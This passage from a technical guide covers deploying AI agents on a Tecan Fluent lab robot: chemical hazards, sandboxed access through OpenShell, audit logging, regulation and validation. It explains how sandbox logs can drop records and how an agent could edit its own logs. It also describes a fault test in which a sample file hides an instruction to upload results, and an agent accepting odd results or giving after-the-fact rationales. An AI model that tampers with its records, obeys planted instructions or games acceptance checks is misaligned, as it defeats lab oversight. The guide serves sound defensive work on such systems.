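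The larger arms have fewer of these protections. The 96-channel arm can use liquid-level detection only in troughs, and the 384-channel arm has no sensors for it. With some types of tip box, the 96-channel arm also can't detect an empty box, so it continues without tips and may draw liquid into the arm. An agent that moves a protocol to a larger arm to save time could lose these checks without any warning in the protocol, so a change of arm should count as a new protocol.

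Barcode scans can catch swapped sample plates, but they can't detect the wrong buffer in a correctly labelled bottle. Laser scanners are optional on Fluent, and Tecan's *Liquid Handling*, an index of help articles, includes instructions for using barcodes on Tecan consumables in FluentControl.

Tecan also offers DeckCheck, a camera system that views the deck from inside the front of the machine. Tecan forbids connecting the cameras' Ethernet interface to a network, so developers can't use such a connection to send the pictures to the agent.

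#### Stopping the robot

A technician who sees liquid spreading across the deck can halt the arms by opening the front panel, unless the Fluent has optional door locks or is inside an external enclosure that has them. The locks keep people from interrupting a run by accident, but they also mean the technician has to request a pause on the touchscreen. Laboratories should ask Tecan whether their configuration has a separate emergency-stop button, and test every way of stopping the robot while it is pipetting water.

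One type of front panel covers only half the opening, so people can load samples during a run. Tecan warns that the moving arms can injure a hand reaching through the gap. An agent makes this more dangerous because it may start a run when nobody in the room expects one. With a half panel, it seems sensible to let only a person standing at the instrument start a run.

### Checking the result

The eight samples use all 96 wells, so a control must replace one sample. The technician could fill the first well of row H with a dye of known strength and let the robot dilute it along with the seven remaining samples. In the 10 µL version, the dye reading in column 2 would be less than a tenth of the reading in column 1, instead of about half.

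Comparing the rows with one another wouldn't reveal this, because all eight would be wrong by the same factor. The scientist should set a fixed target for the readings before the run. Otherwise an agent could accept a strange result to finish the job and justify it afterwards.

Tecan sells a QC Kit and recommends it for regular checks of the larger arms. These checks show whether the robot delivers the commanded volume, so an arm that accurately delivers 10 µL on command would pass even if 10 µL was the wrong volume to request. The laboratory still needs them, because it is hard to tell from a control well whether a pump is worn or a command was slightly wrong.

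The 10 µL mistake is harder to notice than the overflow but easier to repair if somebody reads the control before the plate is discarded. The technician can then probably repeat the dilution, because 190 of the original 200 µL are still in column 1. After the overflow, the samples in column 1 may be contaminated.

### Dangerous materials

A run with correct volumes can still injure someone. Many DNA extraction kits contain guanidine salts, which can release toxic gas when mixed with bleach. Suppose a morning run discards a guanidine buffer into the liquid waste, and an afternoon run flushes the same waste line with bleach. Neither protocol contains both chemicals, so someone reviewing them separately would miss the hazard. The hazard check therefore has to include what is already in the waste container.

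Flammable liquids are another problem because Fluent isn't explosion-proof. Tecan warns that a spark from the robot's electronics could ignite vapour from a volatile liquid. An agent trying to shorten a drying step might replace water with acetone. The robot could pipette the acetone without any error while the vapour accumulated behind the front panel.

With biological samples, the danger may appear only after the run. If the agent shortens the heating step that inactivates a virus, the robot will finish normally, and the next person to open the plate may be exposed. Tecan supplies a biohazard sign for users to attach to the door but makes the laboratory responsible for knowing what is on the deck and following the law on dangerous materials.

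#### What models may fail to notice

Language models are trained on a lot of text about laboratory safety, and a good one will probably identify the danger of mixing bleach and guanidine if asked about it directly. Noticing that danger unprompted in a 200-step protocol is harder, and identifying a physical problem from an error message can be harder still.

When Claude was running a protein assay at the biotechnology company Genentech, staff had to explain to it that errors from foaming samples were physical failures and not software bugs, according to Anthropic. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of reports by Genentech and other laboratories, adds that Claude first responded to a bubble error by trying again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles. After staff explained the cause, Claude moved to clean wells and mixed less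 for the rest of the run.

Bubbles in a protein solution are harmless to people, but repeating a failed step could be dangerous if the reaction gives off heat or gas. The case doesn't measure how often models miss real hazards, so a laboratory should test the model it plans to use. A safety officer could take 40 of the laboratory's own protocols, add a realistic hazard to 20 of them, and ask the model what could go wrong in each, without giving it a list of answers to choose from.

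The officer should count missed hazards and false alarms separately. Even if the model found all 20 hazards, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. That may be good enough if the model is a second check that sometimes catches what a person overlooked, but not if it is the only check.

#### Who should review a hazardous run

The person at the instrument may not be the right reviewer. Tecan's manual requires a Key Operator to have extensive knowledge of the application, but doesn't require an Operator to have any. An Operator can check that the deck matches the plan, but Tecan doesn't expect them to know which reagents react with each other.

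For routine work, the laboratory's safety staff can assess materials in advance and list the permitted substances, with maximum amounts, allowed combinations and the waste container for each. Ordinary software can then check every protocol against this list and the current contents of the waste containers. The agent should be able to read the list but not change it.

The software should hold any protocol that includes an unlisted substance or combination until a person has reviewed it. A chemical safety officer should review new solvents, reactive mixtures and changes in heating. A biosafety officer should review work with infectious material, human samples of unknown status, or genetically modified organisms. Both officers need to see the whole sequence of planned runs, because someone with bad intentions could split a dangerous procedure into requests that look harmless.

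### Other designs for agents on laboratory equipment

Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS) puts the limits close to the device. Each instrument has a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read" and "write" into the instrument's own commands. Users describe the instrument in ordinary language, including facts often found only in a paper manual, such as the weight of a robot arm. From this description, the driver generates a file for the agent that lists what the instrument can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply.

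A driver of this kind could reject a command to put 1,000 µL into a small well, whichever agent sent it. A volume of 10 µL would fit in the well, so the driver would need information about the experiment's purpose to reject it.

The best evidence on these limits comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, then deliberately caused six faults. They removed a plate, rotated a plate, kept the reader busy, disconnected a camera, made a device unreachable and left an emergency stop active. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. The tests did not include a wrong volume or a dangerous mixture.

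The same team used MHS for serial dilutions and worked about three times faster than before. In the first run, the highest concentration, 200 µg/mL, saturated the reading and gave a poor fit. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration and repeated the experiment, then accepted the new result without asking anyone. This was the right decision for that plate. But an agent that judges only the fit might respond to the 10 µL mistake by repeatedly changing the concentration range, without ever checking the transfer volume.

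Anthropic reports that Tecan is adding MHS support to Fluent, so that agents can find and operate the robots directly. Tecan doesn't mention MHS in its December release, and the MHS and OpenShell projects may be separate. If they were combined, OpenShell could control whether an agent may contact a robot, and the MHS driver could control which commands the robot accepts. Laboratories can't yet judge how strict such a driver would be. Anthropic was still building safety evaluations with its partners when it opened the preview in August, and noze found no public specification at the end of the month.

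HighRes, which makes laboratory automation systems, and the instrument maker Thermo Fisher announced collaborations with NVIDIA in January. HighRes uses NVIDIA's Nemotron model in CellarioOS, its software for coordinating laboratory equipment, to turn a scientist's request into a workflow that the machines can run. It also uses NVIDIA's Isaac Sim to plan laboratories with digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real equipment, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 to help its robots recognise objects.

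Object recognition could find a missing plate or a tip box in the wrong place, which a simulation can't do. It wouldn't help much in checking a clear liquid in a correctly placed trough. HighRes planned live demonstrations for February, but its announcement contains no error rates and doesn't specify where device limits apply. CellarioOS would be a natural place to apply them, since it already coordinates the equipment.

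Thermo Fisher's aims are broader. According to NVIDIA (2026), the companies want agents that write protocols, run experiments and check quality during the run, without continuous human intervention. These checks could catch the 10 µL mistake at column 2, before the robot has used the rest of the plate. As with HighRes, the announcement gives no results and doesn't explain what would stop an unsafe command. SelectScience's *Thermo Fisher Scientific collaborates with NVIDIA to bring AI into the lab* (2026) describes a progressive increase in automation, so agents may take on this work in stages.

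Of these projects, only MHS has produced evidence that a system blocked faults on real instruments. A buyer comparing the others should ask each company to demonstrate how its system handles a wrong volume, a missing plate and a forbidden mixture.

### How much freedom the tools should give

The instrument server could offer the agent a `transfer` tool, which moves any volume between any two wells, or a `run_dilution` tool, which takes only a dilution factor and a number of columns. With `run_dilution`, the server calculates the transfer volume itself as V = D / (F − 1), where D is the volume of diluent and F is the dilution factor. With 100 µL of diluent and a factor of 2, V is 100 µL.

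With `run_dilution`, the agent can't send 10 µL by mistake. It could still ask for a factor of 11, but a person approving the run would notice "11-fold" much more easily than a wrong number in a long list of transfers. The laboratory can also test the tool with dye at each permitted factor, but it couldn't test every sequence of transfers that an agent might invent.

The disadvantage is that the agent can design only experiments somebody anticipated. If an enzyme's activity changes sharply between columns 5 and 6, a scientist might want smaller steps there and larger ones elsewhere, which `run_dilution` doesn't allow. Genentech's staff asked Claude to find good pipetting speeds for different liquids, which it couldn't have done with a tool that fixed the speed. It arrived at about 140 µL per second for water and 10 µL per second for a solution of the protein albumin, and the company's experts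 considered both reasonable.

An agent with narrow tools can still make useful discoveries. GPT-5 found a cheaper mixture at Ginkgo without controlling how the robots moved liquid. A laboratory can also add parameters to its tools as needed. An optional parameter for the highest concentration, for example, would have allowed the correction that the agent made at Carnegie Mellon.

Another solution is to give the agent broad tools during development and remove them before the real work. QuEra, a quantum computing company, did this with a laser that sometimes lost its precise frequency. Four people had spent several months on a recovery script that worked 58% of the time. Claude rewrote the script overnight by testing hundreds of changes on the laser. In a blind test with no agent involved, the new script succeeded in 695 of 700 attempts.

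A laboratory could do the same with a liquid handler that contains only water and dye. The agent could try any volumes, speeds and sequences, then save the best as an ordinary method. Scientists would then validate the method. For patient samples, the agent would get only one tool, which starts that method.

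## Keeping records and validating the system

Suppose the dilution with 10 µL transfers gets past every check, and three weeks later a scientist notices that her results make no sense. She has a plate number and a date. To find out what happened, she needs records from three places:

| Record | What it would show about this run | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell's audit log | `tool-bridge` called the instrument server at 14:02, and OpenShell allowed it | The volume and the reason for it |
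| The instrument's record | The robot moved 10 µL from each column to the next | That the scientist had asked for a twofold dilution |
| The agent's record | The request, the plan, and the step where 100 µL became 10 µL | Whether the robot did what the agent asked |

Tecan bases its promise of auditable decisions on the access log, which covers only the first row. The reason for the 10 µL would be in the third row. Tecan may well keep the other two records too, but it doesn't describe how it would link them.

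### What OpenShell records

OpenShell writes its security events in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), an open format that many monitoring tools can read. The one-line log entries are summaries of fuller records, which NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* describes. For an agent that tried to upload results with `curl`, a shortened record would look like this, with invented host and sandbox names:

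```json
{
  "class_name": "Network Activity",
  "time": 1791996125789,
  "severity": "Medium",
  "action": "Denied",
  "disposition": "Blocked",
  "status_detail": "transparent_tcp_policy_denied",
  "dst_endpoint": {"domain": "files.example.net", "port": 443},
  "actor": {"process": {"name": "/usr/bin/curl", "pid": 2187}},
  "device": {"container": {"name": "dilution-agent"}},
  "metadata": {"uid": "b885957d-124a-4af7-9eef-75cc410ff070"}
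}
```

The time is in milliseconds since the start of 1970, so this attempt happened at 16:42:05 UTC on 14 October 2026. The `uid` identifies the event and stays the same if somebody exports the record again.

The record identifies a program and a sandbox, but not a person. The gateway keeps separate records of which user created a sandbox, changed its configuration or ran a command in it. If three scientists share one sandbox, these records may not show which of them asked for a dilution. The software that accepts the scientists' requests should record who made each one.

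OpenShell also records less about files than about network connections. It logs the limits on file access that it applies at startup, but NVIDIA lists no event for when the agent later tries and fails to open a file, so an attempt to edit a protocol template would probably leave no trace in the audit log. It is safest to read Tecan's statement that the log holds every access request as referring to network requests.

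### Keeping the log

The full records are off by default. This command turns them on for every sandbox, normally within about ten seconds:

```
openshell settings set --global --key ocsf_json_enabled --value true
```

The gateway's own records need a separate entry in its configuration file.

Neither setting keeps the records for long. The gateway holds the latest 2,000 log lines for each sandbox in memory, and they disappear when the gateway restarts or somebody deletes the sandbox. An agent that checks the robot's status every five seconds makes 720 requests an hour and could fill those 2,000 lines in under three hours. The supervisor also writes daily files but keeps only the three most recent of each type. With Docker or Podman, these files are in temporary storage and disappear when the supervisor's container stops.

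A laboratory has to copy the records to permanent storage as OpenShell produces them. The simplest way is to have a log collector read the supervisor's output and save the lines marked `OCSF-JSON`. Security monitoring tools such as Splunk and Elastic can take in the records. OpenShell can also send them directly to a collector that supports OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring data.

Even then, some records may be missing. A promotional page from NVIDIA calls the log a "complete record" of what each agent tried to access, but the documentation calls collection "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history". The supervisor's output passes through a queue of 1,024 lines, and when the queue is full, OpenShell drops new lines rather than delay its access checks. This is a reasonable choice for security software, but a laboratory may have to prove that nothing is missing.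 It can compare the log with the instrument server's own list of calls. If the server received 212 calls and the log has only 209, the laboratory knows that three are missing.

### Recording the agent's plan and reasons

The agent's record should contain the scientist's request, the documents the agent read, each draft of the protocol, the tool calls and the replies. It should also include the reasons the agent gave at the time, although these may not be the real cause of what it did. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) lists after-the-fact rationales among the features of language models that clash with validation requirements. If somebody asks the agent three weeks later why it chose 10 µL, it will probably give a fluent answer, but it will be generating a new explanation rather than remembering the decision.

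The drafts are better evidence. If the first draft had 100 µL and the second had 10 µL, the scientist can look at what the agent read between the two. Perhaps it opened a protocol for a tenfold dilution, or a simulation returned a warning that the tips were too small.

An agent that keeps its own record in its working folder can also change or delete it. It is safer to collect the record outside the sandbox, where the agent's traffic already passes through the supervisor. OpenShell supports "middleware", programs that can inspect outgoing requests and incoming replies. A laboratory could write middleware that saves everything the agent sends to the language model. Many agents send the whole conversation with each request, so the last request before a run would contain most of the history. The saved conversations may include patient data or unpublished results, so they need the same protection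 as the results themselves.

### Linking the records for one run

The three records are much more useful if they share a run number. The instrument server could create the number when a person approves the protocol, then refuse any `run_protocol` call that doesn't include it. The linked record for the dilution might look like this, with invented names and values:

| Field | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
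| Run number | R-0412 | Instrument server |
| User and request | A. Keller: "Dilute these eight samples twofold across the plate" | The program that accepts requests |
| Model version | The exact version used, not just "latest" | Model service |
| Agent software | The ID of the sandbox's software image | OpenShell, with Docker or Podman |
| Policy version | Revision 7 and its hash | OpenShell |
| Protocol version | Twofold dilution, version 3, with a checksum | FluentControl |
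| Approval | M. Rossi approved version 3 at 13:48 and checked the deck at 13:57 | Approval software |
| Access request | The ID of the `run_protocol` call, allowed at 14:02 | OpenShell |
| Instrument events | Eleven transfers, with one tip error at column 6 and one retry | FluentControl |
| Result | The plate reader's file, and whether the dye control passed | Plate reader |

When OpenShell reloads a policy, it logs the policy's hash, a fingerprint of the file like the digests it takes of programs. The operator can retrieve an old revision with `openshell policy get <name> --rev <version>`. For the Fluent Gx, the version of its Fluent robot for regulated laboratories, Tecan advertises a log of all actions for each sample, which FluentControl can upload to a laboratory information management system (LIMS), the database where many laboratories track their samples. According to Lab Manager's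 *Tecan to Launch Fluent® Gx Automation Workstation for Use in Regulated Laboratories*, the Gx also has a tool that checks whether anyone has altered the electronic records.

Connecting OpenShell's log entry to the run takes a little programming. OpenShell assigns an ID to each HTTP request it inspects, logs the ID and adds it to the reply in the `x-openshell-request-id` header. The instrument server doesn't receive this header, but `tool-bridge` does and can save the ID with the run number. A middleware program also receives the ID and could save this record outside the agent's reach. Matching the records by time alone would be less reliable, because the computers' clocks may differ and several requests can arrive in the same second.

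The ID shows only that OpenShell allowed the call, so FluentControl's record still has to confirm the run.

### Audit logs and audit trails

Suppose an agent has permission to write to the laboratory's results database and changes a reading from 0.42 to 0.24. OpenShell's audit log would show that OpenShell allowed a request to the database. An audit trail, in the regulators' sense, would contain both values, who made the change and when. Agilent describes an audit trail as the "who, what, when, where and why" of a piece of work. The audit trail has to come from the database, because OpenShell doesn't keep the old value.

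In the United States, the main rule is 21 CFR Part 11, on electronic records and signatures. It applies to electronic records that other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require, such as test results for a batch of medicine. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, requires secure, time-stamped audit trails of operators' actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not hide earlier information, and the audit trail must be kept at least as long as the record. A laboratory that used OpenShell's three daily files as its audit trail would not meet that requirement.

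OpenShell can still help with other parts of the section. Its access rules support the requirement to limit system access to authorised individuals. The section also requires checks on the order of steps where appropriate, and the instrument server can provide these by blocking each run until somebody has approved it. The laboratory has to hold individuals responsible for actions under their electronic signatures. An agent can't take that responsibility, so a person has to sign the approval from an account the agent can't access.

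According to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), the FDA exercises discretion in enforcing certain requirements on validation, audit trails, retention and copying, but not in enforcing the underlying rules that require the records.

### The European annexes

The European Union's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules cover the production of medicines, including the quality tests on each batch. Under Annex 11, which covers computerised systems, companies should consider, based on risk, keeping an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions, and should document the reason for each one. The version in force dates from 2011 and, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes, was not written with machine learning in mind.

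*Annex 22*, on AI, is new and much stricter about agents. European regulators and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published the text for consultation. It covers models that always give the same output for the same input, and states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff must make sure that the model's outputs are suitable.

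Under this text, an agent shouldn't run the test that decides whether a batch of medicine goes on sale, even inside OpenShell. It might still be allowed to draft a protocol that people then validate and run without the agent, but a company should check this with its inspectors first.

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, after about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending final texts of both annexes to the European Commission. The rules may take effect later than that.

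The restriction on language models could also change. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, comments on the draft suggested support for allowing them, and the agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to examine possible safeguards. It asked experts how reliably guardrails can contain a model's errors, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models even with safeguards. A company planning a system now should design it to comply with the draft and not count on the restriction being relaxed.

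### Clinical and research laboratories

Annexes 11 and 22 don't normally apply to a hospital laboratory that tests patients' blood, because it doesn't manufacture medicines. In the United States, the rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require a laboratory to check a test's performance before it reports patients' results. If the laboratory modifies a test that the FDA has cleared, it has to establish the test's accuracy and precision itself. An agent that shortens an incubation to save time could therefore turn a cleared test into a modified one without anybody intending it. Many medical laboratories elsewhere follow ISO 15189, an international standard for quality and competence.

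A university group looking for a better enzyme may not have to follow any of these rules. It still benefits from recording the run number, protocol version, model version and raw data, because it can't repeat its own experiment without them. Electronic signatures and formal change control would probably take more work than they are worth. The group should find out early whether its data might later support an application to a regulator, because it can't create a proper audit trail afterwards.

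### Validating the system

Validation means showing, with documented tests, that a system does its intended job. A research laboratory can use a short version of the procedure below. The draft of Annex 22 is a useful guide even for laboratories it doesn't cover.

#### Define the intended use

The laboratory first writes down what the agent may do, in enough detail to test. For example, the description could read, "The agent starts the released twofold dilution method on one Fluent, for one to eight samples in salt buffer, after a person has approved the run." "Help with dilutions" would be too vague. The description should also list unusual inputs, such as thick samples or a half-empty plate, and what the agent should do with each.

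The laboratory then sets the acceptance limits, before any testing. PIC/S's draft requires them to be at least as strict as the performance of the process the model replaces, so the laboratory has to measure its technicians' error rate for dilutions, which many laboratories won't have.

#### Test allowed and denied requests

The operator then tests the OpenShell policy with the instrument server connected to a simulator. One call to each permitted tool should succeed. Calls to a forbidden tool, an unlisted host and an unlisted program should all fail, and so should an attempt to send a credential placeholder to the wrong service.

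A test should pass only if the operator sees an error message and confirms that the log has a record with `action` set to `Denied` and that the destination received nothing. The last check matters most because it would reveal a rule left in audit mode.

The log needs its own test. The operator can send several thousand requests in a burst and check how many appear in permanent storage. One request may produce several records, so the operator should count unique request IDs instead of lines.

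#### Repeat known protocols

Next, the agent runs protocols whose correct results the laboratory already knows. In the dye dilution, each column should have half the concentration of the one before. If the laboratory tolerates a 5% error in the transfer volume, the ratio between neighbouring columns can range from 95/195 to 105/205, or 0.487 to 0.512. A ratio of 0.487 at every step would leave column 8 about 17% too weak, so the laboratory also needs a limit on the error in the final concentration.

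Suppose the agent completes 60 runs, all within the limits. The earlier estimate of 3/n puts the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate at 5%, and the exact formula gives almost the same:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

At 20 runs a day, a failure rate of 4.9% would mean about one failed run every day.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Sixty runs in two days with one technician and one bottle of dye are hardly independent, because a fault in the bottle would affect them all. It is better to spread the runs over several weeks, with different staff and batches of reagent.

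PIC/S's draft also requires enough test data for each subgroup. If the 60 runs are split equally among four sample types, each type has only 15 runs, and the upper bound for each type is 18%.

One failure in 60 runs raises the overall bound to about 7.7%. The laboratory can't discard the failed run and do another. To keep the bound at 5% with one failure, it would have needed to plan 93 runs from the start. If it finds the cause and changes the system, it should begin a new series.

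#### Inject faults

A system that works well in ordinary runs may still fail when something breaks, so the laboratory should cause faults deliberately, using only water and dye:

| Fault | What should happen | What the records should show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's protocol has 10 µL transfers for a twofold dilution | The instrument server refuses to start | The requested and calculated dilutions |
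| The tip box has three empty positions | The run pauses and a person decides what to do | The error, the decision and who made it |
| Somebody unplugs the agent machine's network cable at column 6 | The run finishes or stops safely, depending on the method, and staff get an alert | The last command that the robot completed |
| A sample file contains a hidden instruction to upload results | OpenShell blocks the upload if the agent tries it | The file's text and the denied connection |
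| The log collector stops | The instrument server refuses new runs | When the gap began and ended |

The laboratory has to program the last response itself, because OpenShell keeps allowing connections when its records have nowhere to go.

These faults are also a good way to test the records. A colleague who wasn't in the room gets only the run number and has to work out what went wrong. If she can't find the 10 µL mistake the same day, nobody is likely to find it three weeks later.

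#### Retest after a change

PIC/S's draft requires companies to assess every change to the model, the system or the process, and to justify any decision not to retest. After switching to a new model or substantially changing the agent's prompt, the laboratory should repeat the tests with known protocols and injected faults, and restart the run count at zero. A model service may update a model without changing its name, so the laboratory should ask for a fixed version and repeat a few test requests every week.

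After a policy change, the operator usually needs to run only the tests of allowed and denied requests, which a script can do in minutes. The operator should make the change while the robot is idle, because OpenShell closes existing connections when new rules take effect. If a new policy is invalid, the supervisor blocks all new connections by default until it gets a valid one. NVIDIA offers a setting that keeps the last valid policy active instead. The default is safer for data, but during a run it could cut the agent off from the robot.

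Using a tool for a new kind of work also counts as a change. Pharmaceutical Online describes a company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, with staff approving each rating. The tool's training data came from a site that made sterile products, and the company then used it at a packaging site. It rated every problem there as low or medium, including some that should have been high. Each rating looked reasonable to the person who approved it, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that its training data doesn't cover.

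A laboratory could make the same mistake by testing an agent on salt buffer and then giving it blood plasma, which is thicker and can foam. The laboratory should first repeat the dye tests with plasma, and compare results across months as well as run by run.
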